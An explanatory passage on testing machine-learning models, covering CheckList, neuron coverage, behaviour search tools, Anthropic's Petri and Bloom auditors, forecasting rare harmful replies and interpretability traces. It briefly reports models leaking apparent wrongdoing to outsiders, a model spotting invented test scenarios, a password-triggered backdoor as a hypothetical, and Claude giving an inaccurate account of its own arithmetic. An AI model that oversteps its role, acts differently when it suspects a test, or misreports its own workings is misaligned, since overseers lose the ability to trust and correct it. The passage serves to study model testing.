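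Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a different way to divide up the testing in CheckList (2020), a method for testing language software. Testers list the abilities that a program needs, such as handling negation, and write short tests for each. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, describe three types of test, which a program that judges whether a review is positive or negative might face:

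- A minimum functionality test has one correct answer. The program should call "The movie was not good" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter. The program should give the same answer if "Mary" becomes "Maria".
- A directional test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction. If the tester adds "I hated it" to a review, the program shouldn't become more confident that the review is positive.

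Only the first type requires a correct label for each sentence, so testers can apply the other two to large amounts of unlabelled text. In one experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't and found almost three times as many faults.

But the checklist covers only what someone thought to include. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that the published tests for reviews change the names of people but not of organisations. They also studied models trained on the tests. These models improved greatly on the abilities covered by the training examples, but sometimes got worse on ordinary data and on other abilities. Some learned tricks that passed the tests but failed very badly on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary examples into the training prevented this. A developer who trains a model on a checklist should therefore keep some abilities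 out of the training and test those separately.

### Counting the units that a test switches on

Software engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. This is of little use for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore*, a paper on a testing program of the same name, proposes neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = units that at least one test input switches on / all units.

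A unit counts as switched on if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Ten random inputs were enough to run all the code of every network tested, but they never switched on more than 34% of the units. All 10,000 MNIST test images together switched on between 57.7% and 83.6% of the units in each of three digit classifiers.

The DeepXplore program needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an input on which they agree, then gradually changes it to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a unit that no earlier test had activated. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the input. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, about one a second on a laptop. In one case, a self-driving network correctly turned left on the original picture but steered into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The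 method can't find errors that all the networks share.

Disagreements between networks are useful, but high neuron coverage is weak evidence that a test was thorough. The three-unit network described earlier shows why:

max(0, x) − 2max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

The network's output forms a triangle for inputs between 0 and 2 and is 0 everywhere else. The input x = 3 switches on all three units, so one test achieves 100% coverage. But the output there is 0, so the test misses the triangle.

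The same thing happened with real networks. A test set of PDF files activated every unit in the networks trained to detect malicious ones, yet DeepXplore still found malicious files that such networks classified as harmless. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that a test generator exposed fewer faults and produced less natural inputs when they pushed it towards higher coverage.

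Coverage may be more useful for choosing which test cases to label. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing them in 1,640 experiments. Methods that favour varied inputs, a group that includes neuron coverage, estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. But accuracy is an ordinary test score, so better estimates of it don't reveal what the score leaves out.

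### Searching for a behaviour

Instead of choosing inputs and seeing what a model does, testers can choose a behaviour and search for inputs that produce it. Bayes-TrEx, a tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does this with Bayes' theorem:

P(input | behaviour) ∝ P(input) × P(behaviour | input).

It therefore favours inputs that are realistic and likely to produce the behaviour. *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* (Gordon, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants to see X-rays that a network misdiagnoses with high confidence. These errors are especially dangerous because people tend to trust a confident answer. A random test set may contain very few such errors.

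The same researchers built a similar tool for robots, called RoCUS. It showed that a robot trained to navigate around obstacles passed very close to them, because of how the researchers had collected its training data. Passing this close could cause a collision if the robot's sensors were slightly inaccurate, but a record of whether the robot reached its destination would not have shown the behavior.

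DeepHyperion doesn't need a specific behaviour to look for. It draws a map of where a model fails. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, describe how it works for a digit classifier:

1. People look at handwritten digits and choose features that describe them, such as how bold the strokes are and how many gaps they contain.
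2. The program divides these features into ranges, which form the cells of a grid.
3. It repeatedly alters an existing digit and places the result in the matching cell.
4. Each cell keeps the digit that comes closest to causing an error.

The map for one classifier showed errors on thin strokes, and on bold strokes with a moderate number of gaps. The map for a self-driving system showed that the car left the road on sharp bends, regardless of how many turns the road had. A developer can act on these patterns more easily than on a list of a thousand failed images.

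An improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, spends more time altering inputs that have already led to new entries on the map. It was up to 65% more efficient, and on some maps it filled up to 200% more cells than the original training data did.

People still have to supply the features. Three assessors in the digit study also proposed smoothness, but they agreed on it for only 66% of the images, and the formula for it hardly matched their ratings (a correlation of 0.05), so the researchers dropped it. Without it, the maps might not show that a classifier fails mainly on digits with sharp angles. A cell with no recorded errors could also contain some that the search didn't find.

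### Audits by other language models

For language models, another language model can do much of the searching. Anthropic released Petri, a tool that does this, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "Find out whether the model will deceive its employer." An auditing model then invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. A third model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other behaviours.

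Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. In some conversations, the tested model came across apparent wrongdoing at an invented company and reported it to outsiders. Some models did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. A benchmark would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to write a question about it.

Petri looks for many behaviours at once, while Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures how often a model shows one behaviour the researcher describes. Bloom writes many different scenarios, runs them and has a model score the results. On 40 conversations, scores from the best of the models used as scorers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's scores. Anthropic also made ten versions of a model, each instructed to have a different quirk, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from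 an ordinary model.

These audits cost far less than having people write and read thousands of conversations. But they cover only the scenarios the auditing model generates, and how often a behaviour appears in those scenarios doesn't show how often it appears in ordinary use. The tested model may also detect that a scenario is invented, as GPT-6 Astra often did in AISI's tests.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

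By the rule of three, testers who see no harmful replies to 1,000 prompts can't rule out a rate of nearly 3 in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that the model's reply to it will be harmful. This probability may be one in a million for one prompt and one in ten thousand for another, even if every reply in the test is harmless.

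Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the prompts with the largest probabilities. In many distributions, extreme values follow a regular pattern. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the highest test scores and extend it to the much larger number of prompts that the model will receive in use.

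Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in a hundred has a p of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and one in a thousand has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which means dividing it by 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides it by 1.5 again:

| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Probability of the behaviour |
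|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% |

So a behaviour that testers never saw could become fairly likely for the worst of a million prompts.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against tests with up to a thousand times as many prompts. They report that 86% of the forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is precise enough for a developer to learn that a behaviour will probably appear in use, but not exactly how often.

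The forecast depends on the line continuing and on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, and no test prompt contains anything like it, the tester can't detect the danger from the highest test scores. The tester also has to name the behaviour before measuring its probability.

### Can people read a network as they read a tree?

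Reading the five leaves of the lender's tree can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as the penalty for a raise. Researchers hope to make similar discoveries by studying the internals of neural networks. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute represents the model's calculations with about 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they can trace which features influenced one another and the answer.

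"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. Neither the correct answer nor the model's explanation showed how it had done the sum.

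The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, so they had to add corrections for each prompt before tracing its features. Even for short prompts, a person needed hours to understand the result.

A leaf of a decision tree gives the exact answer for every input that reaches it, while a trace through a language model is an approximate account of one answer to one prompt. Changing a few words of the prompt may produce a different trace. Researchers can test a trace by switching off or replacing features and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. In one test, replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the model's answer about the state's capital from Austin to Sacramento. But to find out whether any prompt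 would lead the model to do something dangerous, researchers would still need to know which prompts to trace.
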